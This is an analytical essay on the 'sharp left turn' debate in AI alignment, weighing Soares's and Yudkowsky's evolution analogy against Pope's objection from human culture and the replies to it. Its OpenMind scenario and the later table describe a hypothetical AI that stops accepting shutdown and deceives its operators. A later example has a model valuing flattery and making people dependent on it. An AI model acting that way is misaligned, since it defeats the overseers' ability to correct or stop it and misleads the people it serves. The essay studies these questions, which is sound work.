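# Does the Sharp Left Turn Argument Survive the Objection from Human Culture?

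## The sharp left turn and the objection from human culture

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in artificial intelligence development at which a system's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Capabilities generalize if they keep working in situations unlike those in training, and a system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Nate Soares, then head of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the phrase in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*.

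Soares compared AI with humans, who learned physics, medicine and spaceflight in a very short time by evolutionary standards and never came to care about what natural selection had favored in them. Critics reply that the human jump had a cause particular to humans: our ancestors began to pass on what they learned, and knowledge accumulated over generations. A language model receives much of that knowledge in training, so if accumulation explains the human jump, AI may have no further jump of that kind ahead of it. Defenders of the prediction think this misses their point, because their argument never required AI to repeat human history.

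### The scenario

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, where it learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. After each batch of text, gradient descent slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A distribution shift is any difference between the situations covered in training and those the system encounters later. The sharp left turn is a prediction about what happens under a very large distribution shift.

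Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough from its training, to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it threatens the entire world more or less by itself. It would not need specific training for its most skilled feats, he argues, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code, is one way the sharp left turn could happen, but it isn't required, since humans surpassed the other animals without it.

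At the same moment, the system's alignment turns out to have been shallow. Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in many video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. It lets certain characters in the games remove it from play, which the company takes as practice for letting people switch it off. It does not strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It answers moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable, and only some of what it learned carries over. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it keeps this lesson because the lesson is about thinking accurately. But it stops accepting shutdown and starts to avoid it, deceiving its operators where deception helps.

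This story is modeled on human evolution. Biologists often describe natural selection as optimizing inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. An ape eats because it is hungry and mates because mating feels good. It cannot reason abstractly about how a meal affects its genes, but in its environment hunger is enough to make it eat what it needs. Someone who watched only apes would see behavior that fits the goal quite well. When humans became able to do this reasoning, they did not start basing their decisions about food and sex on calculations about their genes. They invented condoms, and they fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their pleasure in a meal with explicit fitness maximization. On this reading, better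 reasoning did not make humans more loyal to the original goal.

Jacob Cannell (2023) disputes this reading in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's measure because so many copies of their genes now exist.

Good behavior before the turn would not reassure Soares much. A model that answers moral questions well has shown that it can learn the answers, which he would expect of a capable system whatever its goals. He concedes that the prediction is awkward to test, because he expects little further warning before the turn, and people who doubt it now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if we gained a real technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a left turn, but he cannot specify those thresholds in advance.

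### Four claims in one prediction

The scenario bundles several claims that people often accept or reject together. They are easier to judge apart.

- The reach claim: AI capabilities will generalize to domains far from the training data. For example, a system that learned from games and text turns out to be able to run a bioengineering project.
- The suddenness claim: this will happen quickly compared with the pace at which developers can respond. For example, the system goes from a mediocre biologist to a superhuman one in less time than a round of safety tests takes.
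- The asymmetry claim: values will generalize less far than capabilities when this happens. For example, a system that accepted shutdown in every training game copies itself to another data center once it knows how.
- The evidence claim: human evolution is evidence for the other three. For example, natural selection never rewarded rocket building, and humans build rockets; it did reward reproduction, and humans use condoms.

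Any of these four claims can be true without the others. For example, a system might spread into new fields over ten years, in full view of its developers, and still lose its alignment along the way. Reach and asymmetry would then hold without suddenness, and the outcome would still be bad. The short definition in the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry contains only those two claims and doesn't mention speed or evolution. Soares likewise summarizes his position as the view that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize really well. The evidence claim differs from the other three because it concerns the grounds for the forecast. Refuting it removes a reason for believing the other three, but they may still be true for other reasons.

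Conversely, an AI could become far more capable within months and remain as well aligned as before. People in the field call a rapid rise in capabilities a fast takeoff, and Quintin Pope (2023), whose essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is the main source for the objection from culture, distinguishes this from a sharp left turn. He thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems might come to contribute more to AI research than humans do, or they might seek out new training data for themselves, for instance by running a very fast cycle of biological experiments. In reply to a reader, Pope explained that he would not call such an event a sharp left turn, because that phrase also implies that capabilities end up generalizing further than alignment. He expects alignment techniques mostly to survive both routes, though he considers the one through new data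 riskier. So a critic can grant the suddenness claim, and even much of the reach claim, and still reject the sharp left turn as a whole.

### What culture did for humans

Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when he published the essay in April 2023. That September it won the $50,000 first prize in a contest on AI worldviews run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as the university's *The conscience of AI* reports. The essay disputes the claim that evolution is evidence for the sharp left turn. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, observes that Pope treats human history as evidence for no side, including his own.

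Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. The members of each generation learn throughout their lives, and their brains together take many billions of small learning steps. When the animals die, what they learned is lost. Only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over to the next generation, because some animals left more offspring than others. In the vocabulary of the debate, evolution is an outer optimizer, a process that shapes a learner, and the learning inside each brain is the inner optimizer it produces.

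The process differs for humans in one step, because each generation passes some of its knowledge to the next through culture before it dies. Pope likens this to knowledge distillation, a machine learning technique in which one network learns from another's outputs. Older people give the young better training data than the world alone would, and the young can add to it and pass on more than they received.

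The size of the effect follows from a rough calculation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which is about 630 million seconds. That gives roughly 1.2 billion updates per person per generation. Evolution, by comparison, makes one update per generation, when differences in reproduction shift the gene pool. Now suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the permanent stock of culture:

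1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

Pope rounds this to 100,000. Culture would then advance about 100,000 times faster than genes, even with nearly everything lost at each handover.

This calculation is more an illustration than a measurement. Nobody has a good way to count a brain's updates, or to compare one update with a round of selection across an entire species. Pope treats the two as equal, which he considers conservative because the brain is probably the stronger learner. He also assumes the fraction of learning that is passed on, one in 10,000. The conclusion would still hold if that fraction were far too high. With his other figures unchanged, culture would slow to the pace of genes only if the fraction fell to about one in 1.2 billion. The conclusion depends more heavily on whether learning accumulates across generations. Many animals teach their young something, but if they pass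 on the same few skills every time, each generation gets the same head start. The speed of lifetime learning begins to compound only once the body of skills passed on can grow.

Pope also argues that the abilities of individual ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains grew larger or more efficient, but that this made little difference until culture allowed knowledge to accumulate. On his account, humanity's abilities then rose sharply without a matching jump in what a single brain could do. (Other writers dispute whether culture was responsible, or whether some change in cognition had to come first.) Pope thinks AI forecasts should focus on how one learner's abilities respond to more scale or better algorithms, a response he considers continuous in the human case.

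Pope argues that AI development has no equivalent of human lifetimes whose learning was mostly lost at death. To recreate the human situation, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried two-level training, but at a far smaller ratio. One method he cites spent 10 to 40 times more computing power on its inner loop than on its outer loop, and later work reached about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop removed.

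Developers also throw learning away, since they train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that there is little to recover because each leading model uses several times more computing power than its predecessor. If the factor is ten, perfect reuse of every earlier training run would add about 11 percent to the newest one (a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on). That saving would be useful, but far smaller than the factor of a billion or so that he thinks culture released.

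### The one-time-harvest argument

A shorter and more ambitious argument about language models builds on this account. It concerns the cultural overhang, the knowledge that past human generations accumulated and that any learner able to take it in can use.

1. The human jump in capabilities came from starting to accumulate knowledge across generations.
2. Pretraining hands a language model that accumulated stock.
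3. A learner can take in the stock only once.
4. So AI has no comparable jump ahead of it.

Pope makes a similar-sounding but different claim in his essay when he writes that we have "already figured out and applied the sharp left turn to our AI systems". He means that AI training has already captured the efficiency that evolution failed to exploit, because developers put their computing power into one large model instead of scattering it over millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. His explanation does not involve human text.

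The two arguments also cover different systems. Pope's point about computing power would apply to an AI that learned entirely in simulated worlds and never saw a human sentence, provided its developers trained it efficiently. The harvest argument would not apply, because the system would have harvested no human knowledge and might still encounter it later. Pope comes closer to the harvest argument elsewhere in the essay, where he credits the breadth of human ability to the growth of humanity's "training data". He concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect sudden generality without new data, but he does not claim that the supply of data has run out.

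Pope makes the connection to pretraining explicit, but in a different sense, in an interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment (Filan 2023). Early in the interview, he compares the brain's constant prediction of its sensory input with a language model's prediction of text. He says that in both cases most of the cognition comes from this prediction, with a little reinforcement learning on top to steer it. This comparison is between two ways of learning and does not involve inherited knowledge.

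The earliest clear application to AI training on human culture seems to be a short forum post, *Is there a culture overhang*. Its commenters discuss GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as the current system, so the post probably came before Pope's essay. It starts from the idea that culture has adapted to be easy for humans to learn, pass on and recombine. If AI learns in a broadly similar way, the same qualities should make culture easy for AI to absorb. Progress should then be rapid up to the frontier of human knowledge and through the easy discoveries just beyond it, and slower after that. This is the second premise and most of the conclusion, although the post is about AI timelines and presents the idea as a conjecture.

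Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, supplied other parts of the harvest argument in the same month as Pope's essay. A footnote describes how language let brains compress and share thoughts, and calls this a "one time transition" because nothing is more general than a universal computer. The body of the essay describes training on the internet as a partial distillation of human minds. Together, the two passages come close to the harvest argument, but Cannell uses distillation to explain why language models share human quirks and biases. The one-time event in his footnote is a species gaining the ability to share thoughts. The harvest argument requires the intake of a stock of knowledge to happen only once, which doesn't follow, because a species that already has language can keep learning from its books.

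Soares had already listed a cruder form of the objection in 2022, among the replies he usually hears. On this version, perhaps humans surpassed the other animals simply by inventing culture, and nothing that grows up inside an existing culture can surpass humans in turn. He declined to argue the point there. *Limits to Learning* directly compares pretraining to the stage at which people learn by copying what others have already worked out. The four-line version above is therefore a reconstruction from several people's arguments and should not be treated as Pope's own position.

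Its weakest premise is that the stock can be taken in only once. A system can read a text without getting everything out of it. A commenter on the culture-overhang post noted that GPT-3 could scan a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on errors of judgment without then looking for such errors in itself. The commenter suggested that a system with slightly more capacity to learn might cross a threshold where it could tell the good ideas on the internet from the bad ones and begin to build on the good ones. It would then gain a great deal from text that earlier systems had already read. This kind of overhang would make a sudden jump more likely, which is the opposite of what the harvest argument concludes.

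Cannell's own figures fit that worry. He estimates that human thought runs at about ten tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 10 billion tokens over a 30-year "training run". In 2023 he guessed that GPT-4 may have trained on the equivalent of 1,000 human lifetimes. He judged that it had far more stored knowledge than any one person but still seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason through new problems. If he was right, GPT-4 had taken in most of what people had written down without gaining all the ability that went into writing it, and later systems could gain that ability even if people wrote nothing new.

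Even if every premise is granted, the harvest argument rules out only a second jump of the human kind. Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff remain open. He calls them "vaguely similar" to cultural development, since both feed the results of one round of learning into the next, but he expects them to be less abrupt. The argument therefore bears mostly on how sudden a takeoff would be and to some extent on how far it would reach, and it contains no premise about values.

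### Two replies from the defenders

According to the source-neutral defense, the asymmetry claim holds and the danger is the same whether a new ability comes from inherited text, a better algorithm or a larger machine. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons in accurate and useful thinking, while nothing of similar strength pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers prefer.

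The autonomous-learning defense, which Steven Byrnes (2025) develops in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, locates the danger in AI that can keep discovering things without new human input. A comment under Pope's essay illustrates the idea with a person who spends a week reading AI papers in random order, at exactly one second per word, and who will learn far less than someone free to stop, think, reread and follow whatever looks promising. Pretraining resembles the forced reading. Defenders worry about a system that can direct its own learning, as the second reader does, and can continue after it has used up what humans wrote.

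## What the original argument took from evolution

The sharp left turn argument, as first presented, rested partly on human evolution, although some defenders answer the objection from culture by saying it never did. Soares called the human failure to pursue genetic fitness "the central analogy" and described humans as "the one real example" of intelligence being developed. But in the same post he gave a reason to expect values to lag behind capabilities that doesn't depend on how humans turned out.

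### Humans in the 2022 texts

Soares uses the moon landing to argue for reach and the invention of condoms to argue for asymmetry. He also uses humans to argue for speed. People often tell him that before a small team could build an AI able to kill everyone, a government or some other large actor would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to keep any single AI in check. That works only if capabilities rise gradually enough for the weaker AI to stay close to the strongest. Soares answers that in the history of life on Earth, airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity all rose sharply once humans began to build machines. He does not defend this argument against the objection from culture.

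Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares led, makes a similar prediction in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that human behavior stayed aligned with reproductive fitness even after farming began, which he places 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. In his account, the two diverged later, when a lot of technology arrived quickly and many of the conditions that had kept them aligned failed together. One change he lists is that people "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution".

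The original argument already included culture as something that changed what people wanted, whereas in Pope's essay culture matters because it changed what people could do. Culture may have done both, in which case Pope's explanation of the jump in human capabilities does not affect Yudkowsky's account of human values.

Elsewhere in his list, Yudkowsky gives a more abstract reason why accurate reasoning should carry over to new situations better than intended goals do. He expects this of both natural selection and gradient descent, which makes humans one instance of a general rule. But he also relies on the human example itself, stressing that this happened in the only case anyone knows about.

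### The four claims without evolution

The reach claim has some support that doesn't depend on evolution. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many starting points, because very different tasks all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. If training pushes a system far enough, he expects it to end up there. Evolution is only an illustration in this argument, since the well would explain how natural selection arrived at general intelligence without foresight. Yudkowsky adds the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that a program can surpass human knowledge in a field where the rules determine who has won, but not that a single system can spread from one field into many others. For that, both men rely on the example of humans.

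Without the evolution analogy, the claim of suddenness loses nearly all its support. A system might slide into Soares's well over a month or over twenty years, and his post's only evidence of speed is the bend in the curves when humans arrived. Yudkowsky's warning that many safeguards would fail at about the same time also cites human intelligence. AlphaZero's day of practice is an example of speed unrelated to evolution, but it concerns one game. Pope's explanation weakens the suddenness claim most. If culture produced the bend, and AI training contains no similar step, the main evidence for a sudden change is gone.

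The asymmetry claim has an argument that doesn't depend on evolution, which is that bad reasoning leads to failure in the world but having goals the developers never intended does not. Soares still uses animals to explain the claim. In a footnote, he observes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think enhanced chimps would be readier than enhanced squirrels to give up hunger once they understood genetic fitness. He uses the comparison to explain why a language model's good answers to moral questions do not reassure him. Without evolution, he would keep the abstract argument but lose his only example of a capable mind whose goals differ from what the process that built it selected for.

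The evidence claim depends entirely on evolution. Both men plainly make this claim, although Soares grants that human developers, who can foresee trouble and adjust the training, have better odds than natural selection had.

The claim that the argument "never rested on evolution" is therefore wrong about what Soares and Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. They supported the asymmetry claim with a case that a reader could accept without any view about evolution, but they offered very little such support for suddenness.

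### Later versions

Soares returned to the human case in October 2022 in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, posted under the username So8res. He asks the reader to imagine being offered an operation that would replace their enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that calculates, more accurately than their feelings do, what would help their genes. A person who cared about genetic fitness would accept. He then asks whether the reader would agree to be killed if their atoms became a machine that spread their genes as effectively as possible. He also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

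He then separates two claims that people often conflate in this debate. The first, which he thinks should be uncontroversial, is that humans trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. The second, more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness. His reason is that two goals which mostly agree under ordinary conditions diverge when a powerful system pursues one of them to an extreme. The thought experiments about art and atoms support only the first claim, so the second has to rest on this argument about extremes, which would apply to an AI even if humans had turned out to care about nothing but their genes.

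Pope commented on that post. It is unclear whether Soares replied directly to Pope's essay, which came out six months later.

Evolution is still prominent in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares gradient descent with natural selection in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". A critical response, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, treats this comparison as the book's primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. The book's online supplement handles the comparison more carefully. One page, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, explains that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behavior meets a requirement, and then describes how they differ. The same page also argues, without appealing to evolution, that a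 system can learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

The critic prefers a comparison with animal breeding, which gives a different forecast. Breeders choose which traits they want and check the results in every generation, much as developers choose what to reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also prefers this comparison, tentatively suspects that humans bred for friendliness and accepting correction would show both qualities across the current range of human ability. If the friendliest and smartest people ran the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current humans. That would still be a failure of alignment, but it would come much later than the one Soares predicts.

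### How much the human jump can teach

Soares treats the human jump in ability as a sign that general causes make any learner jump once it becomes good enough, whatever process trained it. Pope thinks the human jump is no evidence either way, because culture would have produced it whether or not such causes exist. He put this point in terms of probability in a comment under Mowshowitz's response to his essay.

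The comparison needs two numbers, the probability of a human jump if general causes exist and its probability if they don't. Bayes' rule combines them with a prior, which is the confidence someone had before looking at the human case:

new confidence = (prior × probability with general causes) ÷ (prior × probability with general causes + (1 − prior) × probability without them)

If someone starts out 20 percent confident (an arbitrary figure) that general causes exist, and thinks those causes would have made the human jump certain, then how much the jump should raise their confidence depends only on how likely it was without those causes.

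| Probability of the human jump without general causes | Calculation | New confidence in general causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) | 33% |
| 1 | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 1) | 20% |

Pope attributes a figure near zero to Soares, which would make the human jump strong evidence. Pope's own figure is close to one. He thinks that because brains learn far faster than genes can change, a jump was bound to come as soon as people could pass on what they had learned. On his figure, observing the jump leaves our confidence at 20 percent.

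Mowshowitz objects that this standard is unusually strict, since we could dismiss almost any argument from past cases by finding some difference in mechanism between the old case and the new one. Pope replies that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the dust on his pillow and the North Korean nuclear program. He accepts that evolution and AI training share some causes, but argues that a shared cause can have opposite effects in the two settings.

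One of his examples is the hypothesis, which he does not fully believe, that learners trained by reward simply do what their training taught them. If true, the hypothesis would be good news for AI, but it also predicts a large gap between ancestral and modern human behavior, because people in the two periods grow up in different surroundings and so receive different training. Pope had already argued in his essay that ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system trained on the savanna and deployed in the modern world, because each person learns from birth. On this view, we would expect the gap that troubles Soares even if trained systems did exactly what their training taught them.

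Mowshowitz finds little comfort in this, because if the result depends so heavily on the data and conditions of each training run, developers, who keep changing both, should expect the alignment of their systems to keep changing too. This is a reasonable worry about AI, but he is no longer using the human case as evidence that alignment breaks when capabilities rise.

His main argument against Pope is a counterfactual. If civilization had taken millions of years to reach its present level, with slow and steady gains throughout, and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. Since a history without a jump would have made us worry less, the jump that did happen has to make us worry at least a little more.

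Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible. It would contradict nearly all his models of how learning systems gain abilities, and he can't say what he would then predict about AI without knowing which models replaced them. Mowshowitz replies that he could easily imagine a culture that honored people for maximizing their genetic fitness. Another commenter objects that being able to write a story does not make it plausible.

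Both of them can be right. Suppose the chance of a human jump without general causes was 0.99. Seeing the jump then raises the probability of general causes from 20 percent to 20.2 percent, while seeing no jump would have lowered it to zero. Mowshowitz is right that the human case counts as evidence if the opposite result would have mattered. But when a result was almost certain in advance, we can learn too little from it to matter, even if we would have learned a lot from the opposite result.

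Mowshowitz partly accepts this. He writes that if the human outcome was sufficiently overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it as evidence, and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it so likely and what those imply for AI. He does not fully agree that it was overdetermined. He adds that people bring up evolution because the mechanisms are not obvious to most people beforehand, and the conclusion alone would look like a giant leap. That explains why the example is useful in teaching, but a listener who understands the mechanism still has to ask whether it is present in AI training.

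### The conditions for a repeat

Mowshowitz disputes every condition that Pope sets for a repeat of the human jump. The first is that developers must deliberately build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, just as the brain's objective leaves out genetic fitness. Mowshowitz doesn't see why this must be deliberate, since an inner learner that arises by accident would be just as real. He suspects that GPT-4 already contains something like one, because predicting what goal-directed people write may involve simulating their pursuit of goals. He also thinks it matters little whether the objective includes human values, because developers are unlikely to get exactly what they intended either way.

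Pope thinks the required gap in optimization, a factor of billions, would be easy to notice. He suggests that anyone who suspects such a gap look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times for every update of the outer process. Mowshowitz calls the number arbitrary and asks why it would not be enough for the inner learner to be better at the things that matter.

Pope also requires that supervision be absent, as it is in evolution, which never steps in when a brain learns habits that are bad for its genes. Mowshowitz believes that current practice is already close to this, and that supervision might not work anyway. His example is how reproduction limits culture. Celibate religious communities could only grow so large, because a group without children depends on recruits. He argues that this kind of check worked better when culture changed slowly, and that many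 more people now live in cultures that are very bad at reproduction. An outer process can therefore lose control of an inner one that speeds up, even if it supervises it constantly.

Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread the list, which gives the conditions for repeating the human jump by the human mechanism and doesn't cover every way an AI could become misaligned. They had also been using "inner optimizer" differently. Pope means the brain's basic learning process, whose nearest equivalent in AI is the training process. He does not mean the values or intelligence that this learning produces, so a character that GPT-4 simulates would not qualify. Mowshowitz admitted that he had not fully grasped the distinction when he wrote his response and was probably still mixing up the two senses. He remained confused about why the human case should need to match so closely before people could learn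 anything about AI from it.

Pope has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Almost no training run comes close to meeting his conditions, so AI development lacks the process that he thinks caused the human jump in capabilities. Mowshowitz's objections describe other ways an AI might come to pursue goals its developers did not intend, and Pope does not deny that these exist. But each of them has to be supported with evidence from AI, because the human case can't support them if the human jump came from a process that AI training lacks.

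Pope's story about car makers makes the same point. Engineers have built several prototype cars, none of which can yet carry as much as one strong person. Someone warns them that larger versions will tend to explode, because an earlier company called EVO-Inc built cars that did. The engineers then learn that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc and fitted armed landmines in place of hubcaps. They can learn almost nothing from this about their own cars, and studying the wrecks might mislead them. They could conclude that the main danger in a crash is flying metal and put armor between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop the fuel tank from catching fire. The engineers still have to worry about the fuel tank, and Pope's argument likewise allows that AI may have dangers of its own.

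Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the story. If EVO-Inc had dominated the market and built the best cars until recently, its landmines would be important evidence of how far we can trust companies to avoid obvious dangers. That holds for companies, because engineers and clowns might cut corners for some of the same reasons. It works less well for natural selection, which is not an organization and makes no decisions, so its record can't show how careful an AI company is likely to be.

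### Why this hypothesis?

Pope also asks why, without the evolutionary analogy, anyone would consider the very specific claim that AI systems will suddenly become general at the same moment as all our alignment techniques fail. We could invent any number of equally specific forecasts, and most would deserve no attention.

Another critic adds that the analogy has no record of predicting anything else about neural networks. For example, it doesn't help researchers choose between Adam and AdamW, two common versions of gradient descent. If the analogy is useless for every ordinary question in the field, there is less reason to trust its one dramatic prediction.

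The demand is fair, and it is hardest to meet for the timing. The forecast in Pope's question combines a sudden jump in ability, a wide spread into new fields, and the failure of every safeguard at once. The human case was the main reason to expect all of these together. If Pope is right about humans, anyone who still expects the combination needs to explain what in AI development would cause it. Pope's own two routes to a fast takeoff provide part of that explanation, but they do not explain why alignment would fail.

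It is easier to defend the less specific forecast that an AI's capabilities will generalize widely and its alignment will not, whether or not this happens suddenly. Soares argues that reasoning has a natural shape while goals do not. This is a reason to take the forecast seriously, and his critics have to answer it directly.

Mowshowitz thinks optimists also have a burden of proof. He accepts that the success of current alignment techniques on current systems is some evidence for optimism, since they could have failed. But the people who expect those techniques to fail have always expected the failure at much higher levels of capability, so success at today's level does not test their prediction.

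### Two disputes about the facts

Several critics deny that human values drifted from fitness in the way Soares describes. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that natural selection never had one constant goal for humans to abandon. It favored pale moths in England, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then pale ones again, and fitness only measures how strongly it favored each color. On his view, selection gave humans many desires, including a desire for children, and people still act on them. Foragers limited their families through infanticide long before modern contraception, and in a 2022 survey only 22 percent of people had no children and wanted none. Cannell counts gene copies and finds that humans have more than 10,000 times as many as one would expect of a typical great ape species. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, takes natural selection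 in its broadest sense to favor whatever goes on existing, and thinks humanity might do extremely well at that. There are good replies to Cannell and Grace. Selection within a species favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if they drive the whole species to extinction, so it did not select for a large population or a long future. Survival is also useful for almost any goal, so a species could survive very well after its goals had changed completely. Sotala's argument is stronger, but in a later comment he accepted the modest version of Soares's point, that a drive can go on operating after its consequences have changed. He rejects only the inference from the human record that an AI would depart catastrophically from its training. He is right to reject it, because the human case gives us no way to estimate how far an AI would drift.

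Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, doubts that anyone understands the human jump well enough to say what caused it. Pope's account requires a huge advantage that went unused until humans began to pass on what they learned. But many animals already had ways to do this, such as teaching and imitation. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which suggests to Kulveit that there was plenty of capacity for copying a parent's behavior. If so, something else must have been missing. He thinks the turning point may have come when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, starting a second evolutionary search that led to things like fire and symbolic language. To show how abrupt such a change could be, he imagines a world where reciting one exact string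 of 128 bits gives an ancestor a 50 percent advantage in fitness. Nothing happens until somebody hits on the string, even though people could have passed it on all along. A commenter defends Pope on the grounds that his argument needs each generation to improve on what the last one knew, which imitation and beaver dams do not allow. Kulveit's doubt still affects how strongly the human jump supports general causes. Someone who gives even odds to Pope's mechanism, and would otherwise find the jump very surprising, should put the probability of the jump without general causes at about 0.5, which raises a 20 percent confidence in such causes to 33 percent. Kulveit claims only this kind of uncertainty, and like Pope, he is skeptical of using human evolution to draw strong conclusions about sudden jumps.

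## Why capabilities might generalize further than values

If the human case can't show how far an AI would drift from its training, the asymmetry claim needs other support. The source-neutral defense looks for it in general facts about learning. Laid out as premises, with no appeal to evolution, it runs:

1. In every field, the world corrects false beliefs and bad methods.
2. Nothing corrects a goal that fits the training cases and departs from the intended goal elsewhere.
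3. Many kinds of training therefore produce the same reasoning skills, while the goal could still be almost anything.
4. Better reasoning uncovers reasons, such as the usefulness of avoiding shutdown, to work against the restraints that developers trained in.

If all four hold, then after a large gain in capability from any source, a system's reasoning will generalize to new fields but the intended goals will not.

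The contrast between beliefs and goals comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in his review of the debate. When a system believes something false, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and gradient descent corrects the error. Yudkowsky thinks questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, have roughly one set of right answers, so even a simple training process will push a system toward them. Goals have no such set, because many different goals are consistent, and a system that held any one of them could keep it after careful thought.

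*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates the contrast with two flaws that training might leave in a model. Suppose the data taught the model that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When it later relies on this habit in a program that simulates a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, so the model finds the error and stops relying on the habit. Now suppose that raters gave slightly higher scores to flattery, and that the model came to value seeming nice while making people dependent on it. The model may notice this about itself, but the flaw doesn't make its simulations fail, so whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

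The claim that capabilities generalize further than values is ambiguous. A system might become honest in training and then stop being honest in unfamiliar situations. Or it might never become honest and only learn to give answers that raters accept, which are usually honest until the situation changes. The flattery example is of the second kind, and so are most of the cases that defenders describe. If the defenders are right, developers who try to protect a system's good values while its capabilities grow may be working with a system that never had those values.

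### OpenMind before and after

OpenMind, the company that Soares invented, ends its training with five apparent successes. In his account they don't all fail together.

| What the AI learned | After the turn | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely | Survives | Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal |
| To give correct answers to moral questions | The knowledge survives but doesn't guide what it does | Knowing what people approve of is useful whatever the AI wants |
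| To pursue objectives that operators describe in English | It still understands the words but no longer obeys | Nothing ties its own goal to the operators' descriptions |
| To let certain characters remove it from a game | Fails | An AI that has been removed can't achieve its goal |
| Not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft | Fails | More resources help with almost any goal |

Soares explicitly describes what happens to the lessons about wishful thinking and shutdown. The other rows follow from his more general claims that the turn ruins the operators' ability to direct the system and that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of its goals.

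Soares thinks these lessons survive because they belong to a single connected subject. He compares them to arithmetic, where a few simple rules explain countless facts about pooling and sharing apples. Someone who has learned only a list of such facts may have a few wrong, and will drop those after learning the rules. Soares expects the AI to drop a trained habit of accepting shutdown in the same way, because it will come to see the habit as a mistake about how to get what it wants.

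That comparison assumes that the habit conflicts with what the AI wants. Learning arithmetic corrects people's arithmetic errors, but it doesn't make them stop keeping their promises. If accepting shutdown were one of the AI's aims, better reasoning would give it no reason to stop. So the table describes what happens to a system that had its own goal all along and learned its good behavior as a set of separate habits. Before the turn, OpenMind's staff could not tell such a system from one that shared their aims, since both would pass all their tests.

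### How reliably the world corrects beliefs

In chess and formal mathematics, a program can immediately check whether it has won the game or whether its proof is valid. Most fields lack such a quick check. In his comment under Mowshowitz's response, Pope writes that the world would look extremely different if we had a reliable and easy way to tell which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies was better. A mistaken theory in economics can last for decades. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict what people wrote, including the errors they keep repeating.

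Slow feedback is a problem for the reach and suddenness claims, because a system can't master a field faster than it can discover its own mistakes there. It is much less of a problem for the asymmetry claim, which requires only that beliefs receive more correction than goals. A bridge designed on a false assumption may stand for years before a storm exposes the error, but a storm can't show whether the designer had the right goals.

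### How far human correction reaches

One objection to the second premise is that developers correct bad goals all the time. Raters mark down answers they dislike, and companies write specifications of how a model should behave and train it to follow them. In a follow-up post, Soares presents this objection through an imagined conversation with the researcher Vivek Hebbar, though he admits he may be summarizing Hebbar poorly. The objection is that each adjustment in training makes the system a little more capable and also gives it a little information about what its trainers value. On this view, developers with an accurate measure of good outcomes could simply keep training until the system was both capable and good.

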